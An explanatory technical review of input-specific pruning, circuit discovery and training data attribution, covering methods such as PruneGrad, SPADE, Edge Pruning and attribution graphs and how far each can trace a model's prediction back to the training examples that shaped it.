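# Tracing Model Outputs to Training Examples through Input-Specific Pruning and Attribution

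## What it means to trace a prediction to parts and to data

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). Its output depends on the calculations it performs on that text and on the training data, which determined the numbers used in those calculations. Researchers have mostly studied these two influences separately. Circuit finding and input-specific pruning isolate the parts of a trained network that produce one prediction. Training data attribution scores training examples by how responsible they are for a model's behaviour. Combining these methods would mean isolating the parts of the network behind a single output, then tracing those parts back to the texts that shaped them.

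Tracing a prediction is harder than it sounds, even for a simple fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with eight billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text with 365 million passages. Given the prompt "Munich Symphony Orchestra originated in the following country:", the model correctly continues with "Germany". Tracing this answer to parts means finding which components of the network produced it. Perhaps a few components respond to "Munich", a few others supply the country, and most of the network hardly matters. Tracing the answer to data means finding which of the 365 million passages shaped those components. When Chang and colleagues ranked the passages with TrackStar, their method for estimating which training texts most affect a prediction, the top result mentioned neither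 Munich nor Germany. It was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

### Parts of a network

A network's weights are the numbers that training sets. Activations are the values the network computes from those weights for a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For each batch of text, the training program computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gave low probability to the text that actually came next. It then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little that way. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training proceeds.

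Pruning means removing weights or neurons (the network's small computing units) from a trained network, often to reduce the computation it needs. Input-specific pruning removes as much as possible while keeping the output on one chosen input nearly unchanged, so what remains is a candidate for the mechanism behind that output. A mask is a list of ones and zeros that records whether each weight, neuron or connection is kept or removed, and a subnetwork is what remains after applying the mask. A circuit is a subnetwork, including its connections, that a researcher proposes as the mechanism behind a behaviour. In transformers, the usual architecture for language models, the nodes of a circuit are often attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are layers of neurons that process each position separately.

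Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of the network and seeing what changes. The replacement values often come from a corrupted input, a near-copy of the prompt with a different answer. *MechRL* (2026) gives the standard example, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right continuation is "John", and swapping a name changes it.

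Faithfulness is how closely a subnetwork or circuit reproduces what the full network computes. One common score is

faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is some measure of preference for the right answer. "Clean" is the full network's value on the original prompt and "corrupted" its value on the altered prompt. "Patched" is the value on the altered prompt after the researcher has copied in the circuit's activations from the original run. A score of 1 means that the circuit restores the whole difference. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for the circuits behind the distinction between living and non-living things, accepts the smallest circuit that reaches 85% on average. That cutoff is a convention, and it leaves room for a good deal of computation outside the circuit.

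Work of this kind can reveal a lot about a single prediction. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of research by the AI company Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an internal step representing Texas before the answer "Austin", and checked it by replacing the Texas features (interpretable directions in the activations) with features for California. The result does not identify the documents from which the model learned where Dallas is.

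### Four meanings of "this output came from that example"

In the loosest sense, tracing an output to a training example means finding an example that resembles the output or supports what it states. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this corroborative attribution and point out that it doesn't depend on the model, since the same sources would corroborate the same answer from a different model.

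Copying is a narrower case, in which the output reproduces a training example word for word. If the passage is long enough, coincidence is unlikely. A completion test checks for copying by giving the model the beginning of a text and comparing its continuation with the original.

The removal effect is causal. To measure it, one retrains the model without the example and compares its output with that of a model trained on everything, ideally over many runs because training involves randomness. One still has to decide what counts as a change. Worledge and colleagues imagine a model that gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If the retrained model answers "3,475,000 meters", the probability of the original wording may have shifted, so a loss-based measure can register an effect that a measure comparing meanings would not. Both measures would count "At least 3,000 kilometers" as a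 change.

Sensitivity describes how the finished model would respond to further training on an example, whereas the removal effect concerns the model's original training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, define sensitivity by continuing training from the final weights twice, once with the example and once without it, and comparing the outputs.

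A text can be traceable to the training data in one of these senses but not in another. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected the 50-token texts whose second half a model reproduced exactly when given the first half, and found 151,598 of them for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Then they deleted every exact occurrence of those texts from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted texts.

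Deleting the matching text did not change the wording of a surviving completion, even though the text matches the output perfectly and anyone looking at the original model and its data would say that the model had copied it. The completion may still have become less probable, which this test would not detect. Sensitivity would probably be low too, since one more copy can hardly change a model that already completes the text confidently, but this is a guess because the experiment did not measure it.

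Most of these completions came from groups of near-copies in the data, in which no single copy was indispensable. Liu and colleagues searched the data for neighbours of some randomly chosen survivors and found near-duplicates every time. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a memorized one, the survival rate fell to about 1%, and the survivors increasingly consisted of predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B, reports that software licences and other boilerplate are prominent among the memorized texts. Such texts exist in many slightly different copies.

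Conversely, a text that the model did not copy can be necessary for its output. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examines 177 email addresses that models came to reproduce during continued fine-tuning. The researchers removed training text that merely overlapped with the names in those addresses and retrained from the preceding checkpoint. The retrained models memorized only 10 of the addresses.

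Chang and colleagues compared two retrieval methods on 5,415 facts such as Munich being in Germany, and the method that did better on resemblance did worse on sensitivity. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by shared words, placed a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, against 51.5% for TrackStar. The researchers then took one training step on each retrieved passage, starting from the finished model, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11% on average and BM25's by 0.83%. This test probably favours TrackStar, which uses gradients and so approximates something close to a single training step. It measures sensitivity and doesn't show what would happen if the model were retrained without the passages. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learned a fact as common as Munich's location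 early in training, and that the final checkpoint therefore responds little to the passages that taught it.

Practical attribution methods show the same disagreement. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used word overlap, embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's content from a separate model), the model's internal states, or gradients. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Between methods that used different sources of information, accuracy passed 65% only for word overlap and embeddings. They did no retraining, so their comparison cannot show which method is right, but a user who picks a method is to some extent choosing what it means to trace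 a prediction to data.

### Who can test what

Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model whose training data is available. Someone who can rerun the training procedure, normally the developer, can directly measure the effect of removing training examples. Even developers can rarely afford to do this. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a small version of the experiment, which removed 50 examples one at a time from a training set of only 1,024 sequences and repeated everything with 50 random seeds. That took 2,550 training runs of GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) treats leave-one-out retraining as an ideal and calls it infeasible for large models and datasets.

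With saved checkpoints and details such as the learning rates, one can trace a training example's influence across the run without repeating it. At each checkpoint, one estimates how a training step on that example would have changed the output, then adds up the estimates. This can identify an example that mattered early but no longer shows in the final gradients, provided there is a checkpoint from the period when it mattered.

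Final-model-only access means having the finished weights and the candidate training data, but not the training procedure or the checkpoints. An outside researcher who downloads an open model with published data has this kind of access. Wei and colleagues argue that such a researcher should measure how sensitive the model is to each training example rather than how much each example contributed, because there is no clear way to determine the contributions afterwards. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start instead from a generated text. They train the finished model slightly towards that text, and slightly away from it, and look for the training samples whose loss changes most. Even this is impossible for the many open-weight models released without their training data.

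Someone who can only send prompts and read replies, as in a chat window, can't prune the model, because pruning requires access to its weights. Completion tests are still possible, but Liu and colleagues showed that a model can complete a text verbatim without having trained on that exact text. They made 2,000 garbled versions of a recent social media post by replacing about half the tokens at random, and fine-tuned models on them. Even a model with half a billion parameters then produced the post verbatim, though it hadn't trained on an intact copy.

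### What an attribution through pruning has to establish

Suppose someone prunes the eight-billion-parameter model to a small subnetwork that still answers "Germany", scores the training passages by their effect on those weights alone, and names the top passage as the source of the answer. That conclusion is justified only if the subnetwork is faithful to the full network and specific to the prediction, its weights are linked to particular examples, and a retraining test confirms the link.

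Faithfulness is the easiest of these to measure, but a subnetwork can pass a test on a single prompt for a poor reason, such as answering "Germany" to every question about an orchestra.

Specificity is meant to rule that out, but the evidence is discouraging. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in each of six tasks, on five models. They first built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks. With their main discovery method, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit consisted of components that recurred in at least half the prompts for that task. These circuits showed little specificity, however, because ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of the other tasks. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but the median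 share of recurring neurons was only 3.9%.

Shared components are a serious problem for tracing predictions to training data. If much the same MLP blocks are found for every prompt, asking which examples shaped those blocks is almost the same as asking which examples shaped the whole model. Neurons look more promising because they recur less across prompts, but low recurrence could mean either that each prompt uses different neurons or that the discovery method is noisy. There is some reason to suspect noise, because two discovery methods applied to the same task agreed less with each other (an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than one of them did with itself across different tasks (0.56).

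A mask identifies which weights matter for an output, but tracing those weights to training examples requires more information because each weight accumulates updates from a great many batches. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) uses influence functions, which rely on gradients and the curvature of the loss, to estimate how training examples affect the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. On average, the influence was spread about evenly over the layers, but for particular outputs it was often concentrated in some of them. Anthropic proposed further research to connect these layer-level patterns to specific neurons and circuits.

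The retraining test is to remove the highest-scoring examples, train the model again, and check whether the prediction changes more than it does after removing the same number of random examples. It should also change more than it does after removing the examples that rank highest without pruning; otherwise, pruning has not improved the attribution. The result also depends on how many examples are removed. Deleting one copy of a software licence may not change the output, even if the output was correctly traced to that copy, because the model still learns the same text from the remaining copies.

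## Pruning image classifiers for a single input

Researchers developed much of input-specific pruning on image classifiers, networks that score a picture against a fixed list of categories. The main experiments appeared between 2019 and 2023 and used networks that are now old and small. Researchers wanted to find the pixels responsible for a prediction. They also call this attribution, but it scores parts of the input, not training examples.

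### Scoring neurons one at a time

A simple way to look for important pixels is to compute the gradient of a category's score with respect to each pixel. The resulting map is usually noisy and highlights a lot of background, because a gradient measures the response to a tiny change and not the effect of taking part of the picture away. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, proposed removing the neurons that contribute little to the prediction on that one image before computing the map. They called the method PruneGrad and stated the pruning problem as

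minimize |f(X, M) − f(X)| over all masks M with at most κ ones

Here X is the image, f(X) is the full network's score for the category, and f(X, M) is the score after setting to zero every neuron that has a zero in the mask M. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter's value at each position counts as a separate neuron. A network with m neurons has 2ᵐ possible masks, far too many to try them all.

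They therefore assume that the cost of removing a group of neurons is the sum of the costs of removing each one alone. They also estimate those costs from gradients instead of rerunning the network for every neuron:

score of neuron i = |nᵢ × ∂f/∂nᵢ|

where nᵢ is the neuron's activation and ∂f/∂nᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with it. The score would be exactly right if the output followed a straight line as the activation fell to zero. One backward pass through the network gives every score, and the lowest-scoring neurons go. A second backward pass, through the pruned network, gives the pixel map.

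For example, a network with four neurons might have the output f = 2n₁ + 0.5n₂ − n₃ + 4n₄. If an image produces the activations below, the output is 6.5.

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Pruning to two neurons keeps neurons 1 and 2 and gives an output of 7. It removes neuron 4 first, although that neuron has the largest weight, because this image does not activate it. The mask for an image that does activate it would probably include it. Keeping only neuron 1 gives an output of 6, which is also only 0.5 away from the original, although the scores of the three removed neurons add up to 1.5. Adding the scores ignores that the positive contribution of neuron 2 and the negative contribution of neuron 3 partly cancel.

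A worse error arises when neurons are redundant. Suppose f = max(a, b), with a = b = 1. Removing either neuron alone leaves the output at 1, so the two individual effects sum to zero, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient does not reliably fix this. If a is 1.01 and b is 1, the gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b, so a gets a score of 1.01 even though removing it would lower the output by only 0.01.

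On ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier of ImageNet photographs, Khakzar and colleagues could remove about half the neurons without changing the output. Removing 70% changed it by 15% on average over 1,000 images. These networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. In ResNet-8, a much smaller network, about half the neurons were already at zero on an average image. If the same is true of ResNet-50, the first half of the pruning removes almost nothing that was in use. Because the 15% is an average, the output may change much more on a particular image.

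The researchers then checked whether the pixel maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced ResNet-50's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared the maps before and after. PruneGrad's maps changed as much as plain gradient maps, which were the most sensitive of the methods compared. Guided backpropagation's maps, which show attractive outlines of the object, changed little, so they can't explain the model's behaviour. Passing this test is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, though, since plain gradients pass it and still highlight mostly unimportant pixels.

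A test called remove-and-retrain is more demanding. The researchers deleted between 10% and 90% of the pixels in every image, starting with the highest-scoring, then trained a new network on the altered images and measured how far its accuracy fell. If the new network can still classify the images, the deleted pixels were not the important ones. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, and Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, because ImageNet would have required too much retraining. PruneGrad clearly beat plain gradients, but only a variant that computes coarser maps from a middle layer beat Grad-CAM, an older method that involves no pruning. The researchers suspect that deleting pixels according to PruneGrad's grainy maps leaves parts of the object visible. The test gives no information about the influence of individual training examples, because it removes pixels rather than whole images.

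### Whether the network used the neurons that remain

A ReLU network can compute the maximum of two numbers as a + h, where h = ReLU(b − a). With a = b = 1, the neuron h is inactive and the whole output comes from a. Removing a raises h to 1, so the output is still 1. Someone who judged subnetworks only by their output would accept b and h as the mechanism behind the prediction, although h was inactive in the original network.

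Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, found the same thing in VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. They wrote a pruning algorithm that deliberately keeps inactive neurons. It repeatedly rescores the neurons and removes the least important one that is still active, so the inactive ones can switch on later. When it had cut the network to a tenth of its neurons, about 69% of those left had been inactive on the original image.

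That is a deliberately constructed worst case. The researchers also tested distillation guided routing, a published method that gives each neuron an adjustable gate and penalizes open gates until most of them close. When every gate started at 1, about 8% of the neurons it selected had originally been inactive. When the gates started at random values, the selection matched the originally active neurons even less closely. A subnetwork that reproduces an output is therefore not necessarily the one that produced it, and the size of the discrepancy can depend on even a minor setting such as the gates' starting values.

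The researchers also restricted the network to each selected subnetwork and searched for an image that would maximize its output. For a photograph of figs, the subnetwork of neurons that contributed most to the original output produced an image of recognizable figs. The subnetworks from the pruning methods mostly produced images close to noise, except for distillation guided routing with gates starting at 1.

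PruneGrad is fairly safe from this problem because an inactive neuron always scores zero and is among the first pruned. In 2021, Khakzar and colleagues kept its score but presented it as a measure of how much each neuron contributed to the original output, no longer as a shortcut to solving the pruning problem. They also added a score based on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that averages a neuron's effect over every set of other neurons that might be present. In the max example, adding a to an empty set raises the output by 1 and adding it to b raises it by 0, so a scores 0.5, as does b. This is better than zero for both, but a single number per neuron can't show that either neuron alone would be enough.

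Another difference is that the 2021 method holds excluded neurons at their original values when computing pixel maps, instead of setting them to zero, and blocks gradients through them. This prevents inactive neurons from switching on. But it also guarantees that the output matches the original, so the match is not evidence that the selected neurons are sufficient.

### Subcircuits for particular images

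Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, pruned networks to preserve the activation of a single filter rather than the final prediction. They scored kernels, the small grids of weights that connect a filter in one layer to a filter in the next, again by activation times gradient. They either removed a kernel or left its trained weights unchanged, so whatever remained was part of the original network. One filter in the third layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, had 12,864 kernels feeding into it, directly or through earlier layers. A circuit of only 13 of these kernels produced activations that correlated highly with the filter's original activations across 2,000 images. The filter apparently detects a magenta dot to the right of centre.

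A circuit that works for all images can contain smaller subcircuits for particular ones. One late filter in a version of AlexNet trained to have sparse weights responded strongly to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The two kinds of picture might share a subtle pattern, or the network might have combined two unrelated detectors in one filter. To find out, the researchers pruned the network once to preserve the response to terriers and once to preserve the response to cylinders. As pruning continued, each subcircuit stopped responding to the other category well before it stopped responding to its own. The two subcircuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer but diverged in later layers, which favours the explanation that the filter combines two detectors.

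Two pruning runs might differ by chance, so Hamblin and colleagues ran a control. They mixed the terriers and cylinders, split them at random into two halves and pruned for each half. These subcircuits overlapped heavily, and each preserved the response to the other half.

For a filter that detects concentric circles, the researchers pruned the network using a single image of a 90-degree arc. The remaining kernels still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. Subcircuits for two different angles shared fewer than a tenth of their kernels. This is encouraging evidence that input-specific pruning can separate computations within one network, though it comes from a few filters that the researchers picked because they expected their computations to be separable.

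### SPADE

*SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023) prunes weights instead of neurons, and considers all the weights in a layer together when choosing which to prune. The procedure for one image has four steps.

1. Make a large batch of altered copies of the image by cropping it, shifting its colours and masking random patches.
2. Run the batch through the full network and record the inputs Xᵢ and outputs Yᵢ of every layer i.
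3. For each layer, find the sparse weights W that minimize ‖WXᵢ − Yᵢ‖², the squared difference between the new layer's output and the recorded one, subject to a limit on how many weights may be nonzero.
4. Put the sparse weights into the network and apply any existing method for producing a pixel map.

Fitting the weights together handles some of the redundancy that makes one-at-a-time scoring fail. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and the inputs are equal on every copy of the image. If one weight must be removed, the best fit sets the other to 2 and reproduces the output exactly. SPADE's sparse network can therefore contain weights that training never produced, such as this 2. That complicates tracing the weights back to training data, although it does no harm when finding pixels. A researcher could avoid this by using SPADE only to choose which weights to keep, and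 leaving those weights at their trained values, but would then have to check faithfulness again.

Finding the best sparse weights exactly is infeasible, so the researchers used approximate solvers. The more accurate one, OBC, took over 16 minutes per image on ResNet-50. A faster one, SparseGPT, took about 23 seconds, or about 3 seconds when the researchers processed 25 images together. They made so many copies of the picture both to make the Hessian of the squared error invertible, as the solvers require, and to keep weights that also matter for slightly different versions of the picture.

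For each mapping method, the researchers chose one sparsity (the fraction of weights to remove) per layer and used it for all images. They made these choices using about 100 examples for which they knew the responsible pixels, working backwards from the last layer and picking the sparsity that gave the most accurate maps. They therefore tuned the pruning to produce accurate maps rather than to find the smallest faithful subnetwork.

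To get examples with a known answer, the researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears, using emoji as triggers. For example, the network labeled a picture of a fox "goose" when a heart emoji was pasted onto it. They tested only images that the network had classified correctly without the emoji, so the emoji was clearly responsible for the change. They scored each map by the chance that it ranks a random pixel from the emoji above a random pixel from elsewhere, where guessing gives 50%. Pruning with SPADE raised the average score across ten mapping methods and 111 test images from 91.01% to 96.55%. The gain was largest for methods that had scored poorly. Guided Grad-CAM already scored 98.03% without pruning, higher than most of the other methods scored with it.

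A control experiment shows that the choice of image for pruning strongly affects the score. When the researchers pruned ResNet-50 on copies of the test image, the average score was 95.6%, against 90.1% without pruning. Pruning on a different image with the same emoji gave 69.7%, and on a random ImageNet picture 59.3%. A mask made for one image evidently works poorly on another, though the gap may be exaggerated because the sparsity levels presumably suited the method's normal use.

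On ordinary images, where no one knows for certain which pixels are responsible, the evidence is weaker. The researchers added pixels to a blank image in order of their importance on the map and recorded how quickly the full network became confident. The fast version of SPADE improved eight of the ten methods on this measure, but it lowered the score of LIME, which had been the best by a wide margin, from 73.2% to 65.4%.

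They also ran a user study with 24 volunteers and 100 misclassified images from a network without a backdoor. Each volunteer saw a synthetic image that strongly activates one category's output neuron and two regions of the original photograph, and was asked which region activated that neuron. Volunteers chose the expected region 69.8% of the time with SPADE and 56.7% without it. More than half of the gain came from volunteers choosing a region more often instead of declining to answer. When they did choose, agreement with the expected region rose from 73.6% to 79.9%. The expected region came from Score-CAM, another mapping method applied to the full network, so the study measures agreement with Score-CAM rather than with a known correct answer.

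Pruning a network once for a whole dataset has had mixed effects on its interpretability. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that moderate pruning made the pixel maps of a small ResNet sparser and more faithful. But *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) cites earlier work that found no significant relationship between the amount of pruning and interpretability in the classifier GoogLeNet. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues got 89.4% on the emoji test with a network that was sparse for all images, slightly less than with the ordinary network.

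Image researchers still prune networks for particular inputs. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) studies networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people. For a chosen set of images, its method keeps the smallest group of channels that can still make the predictions, then draws the pixel maps. The paper warns that accuracy after such pruning doesn't show generalization, because the mask was chosen using the same images. The same is true of a subnetwork selected and tested on a single input. Other researchers have applied input-specific methods to language models.

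### From responsible pixels to responsible training images

To plant each backdoor, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues picked 400 images from the ImageNet training set, pasted the emoji onto them, changed their labels to the target category and trained the network on the data for six more passes. They therefore knew which part of a test image had caused the wrong answer, and the experiment showed that an input-specific subnetwork helps find it.

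The pixel map can't show which of the 400 poisoned images the network learned the rule from. A map that highlights the heart on the fox would look the same whichever of them had the most effect. The poisoned images are surely responsible as a group, because nothing would have led a network trained without them to connect hearts with geese. They are probably about as interchangeable as the near-copies of a software licence, but a pixel map can't show that either.

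The same backdoored network could be used to test training data attribution, which Soltani Moakhar and colleagues did not try. The test would score every training image by its effect on the "goose" answer, once using the full network and once using the subnetwork, and check whether the poisoned images rank highest. Even a perfect ranking would identify the poisoned images only as a group, and searching the training images for the emoji would probably find the same group, so pruning would have to do better than that search to be useful.

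## Finding the circuit behind one language model prediction

Li and Subramani found that pruning whole attention heads or MLP blocks identifies much the same blocks for every prompt, so it reveals little about a single prediction. Researchers have tried three finer divisions of a language model: the connections between its components, interpretable features in its activations, and small pieces of its weight matrices.

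Connections are separable because the components of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a running sum. Each attention head or MLP block reads the sum of what earlier components have written, computes something from it and adds the result. If yⱼ is the output of component j, then component i computes

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where y₀ comes from the input tokens. Each term in the sum is an edge from an earlier component to component i, and a researcher can replace one term while leaving the others alone.

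To find a circuit, a researcher first chooses a way to measure the model's output. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 43. One measure adds up the probabilities of the numbers that are late enough and subtracts those of the numbers that are too early. A circuit that always answered 99 would score very well on this measure without comparing any years. KL divergence is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the circuit's whole output distribution with the full model's, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

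The researcher must also choose what replaces a removed component's output. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can give later components inputs unlike any from training. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, and resampling uses its output on another prompt, often a corrupted copy of the original. With a corrupted copy, the circuit only has to account for what differs between the two prompts. If the copy changes only a name, the circuit can omit the components that detect that a name should come next.

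The researcher then chooses which edges to include. A method called ACDC tests removing them one at a time and discards those that hardly affect the output. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the importance of every edge at once, much as PruneGrad does for neurons, and its estimates are likewise less reliable when parts interact. Finally, the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit and measures the output again, preferably on new prompts.

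### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learned the whole mask together. They froze the model's weights and gave each edge from j to i an adjustable number zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1, so that component i receives

Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ]

where ỹⱼ is the output of component j on the corrupted prompt. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to bring the circuit's output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes most of them towards zero. At the end, a threshold turns each number into a 0 or a 1. Because the edges compete during the same optimization, the method can take account of their interactions.

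The main comparison used GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, and prompts like the one about John, Mary and the drink, built from 30 sentence templates. The researchers searched for circuits on 200 prompts and kept 36,084 others for testing. When each method kept about 3.4% of the edges, the KL divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for edge attribution patching. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, ACDC took over five hours and edge attribution patching took 21 seconds. On two simpler tasks, one with a single template and one with a choice between "he" and "she", the methods were much closer.

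A low KL divergence can't show that the model uses the circuit. To test whether Edge Pruning finds the circuit a model uses, Bhaskar and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Edge Pruning recovered the exact circuits for two programs, one that reverses a list and one that computes what fraction of the letters so far are x's. These transformers have only two or three layers and probably contain less redundancy than trained ones.

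The researchers also tested the method on CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters and about 3.9 million edges, using the task of evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True". They found one circuit using prompts that gave only an instruction and another using prompts with three worked examples. The instruction circuit had 1,041 edges and an accuracy of 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. The worked-examples circuit had 1,464 edges and an accuracy of 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model handles both kinds of prompt in similar ways. Although the instruction circuit was nearly as accurate as the full model, it gave the same answer on only 90% of the expressions, so it got some right that the full model got wrong.

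These are circuits for a task, and the CodeLlama ones came from 3,840 training expressions. The optimizer can drop an edge that matters for a few expressions, because removing it barely changes the average, and can keep an edge that does nothing for a particular expression. A researcher could fit the mask to one prompt and its corrupted copy, but many different masks would probably fit, because there are 3.9 million numbers to adjust and only one prompt.

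### Attribution graphs for single prompts

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents attribution graphs, which show the features that contributed to a model's output on a single prompt and how those features affected one another. The team developed the graphs at Anthropic, using an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To get the features, the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training minimized

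Σ over layers of ‖ŷ − y‖² + a penalty on active features

where y is an MLP block's real output and ŷ is the imitation. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and left a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%.

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so easy tokens did not inflate this figure.

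They then correct the replacement model for the prompt under study by adding an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values from the original run. The corrected model reproduces the original output exactly, but it would do so even with a useless transcoder, because the error terms make up for any error in its output.

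When the attention patterns and normalization factors are held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum. Each earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by a connecting weight, and these contributions are the edges of the graph. Error terms are also nodes, but they have no incoming edges, so a trace cannot go back past them.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The researchers score each node by its influence on the output along paths of every length. They take the absolute values of the edges, rescale those entering each node to add up to 1, and collect them in a matrix A. The total influence is

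B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths of two edges, A³ paths of three, and I is the identity matrix. Keeping only the most influential nodes usually cuts their number by a factor of ten. It also lowers completeness, a score for how much of the important nodes' input comes from nodes other than errors, by about 20%. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and one with 27 nodes had 0.58.

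Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. The graphs' influence scores predicted fairly well how much ablating one feature would change another, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The corrected replacement model also responded to a disturbance much like the original model did after one layer, but the discrepancies grew over later layers, so an individual link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

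The graphs are often uninformative. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. That step happens in the attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless". For a disguised malware request, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of the work, reports satisfying insight for about 25% of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making such graphs from open-weight models and describes the graphs as revealing the model's steps only partially.

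These graphs are also hard to use for tracing a prediction to training data, because their features belong to the transcoder, which the researchers trained after the language model was finished. The language model's training never updated the transcoder's weights, so a feature on the graph does not directly correspond to any weights that a training example changed.

### Dividing the weights themselves

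Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the model's own weights. The researchers, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, call their method adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each U and V is a list of numbers, and Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out. A subcomponent has rank one, so it detects a single direction in its input and writes a single direction to its output. For example, given the input (5, 3), a subcomponent with V = (1, −1) and U = (0, 3) computes 5 − 3 = 2 and adds 2 × (0, 3) = (0, 6) to the output. It adds nothing for the input (4, 4), so removing it does not change a prediction that involves only that input. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns.

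There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one that meets four requirements:

- The subcomponents and the remainder add up to the original weights.
- As few subcomponents as possible matter for any one input.
- Ablating the unimportant subcomponents, in any combination and to any degree, leaves the output the same.
- Each subcomponent is simple.

The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps Δ small. Each subcomponent has rank one, which keeps it fairly simple, and another penalty discourages it from being important on too many inputs. The researchers train a separate network to assign every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. They multiply each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1 and require the model's output to stay about the same. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore stays at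 full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from absent to full strength.

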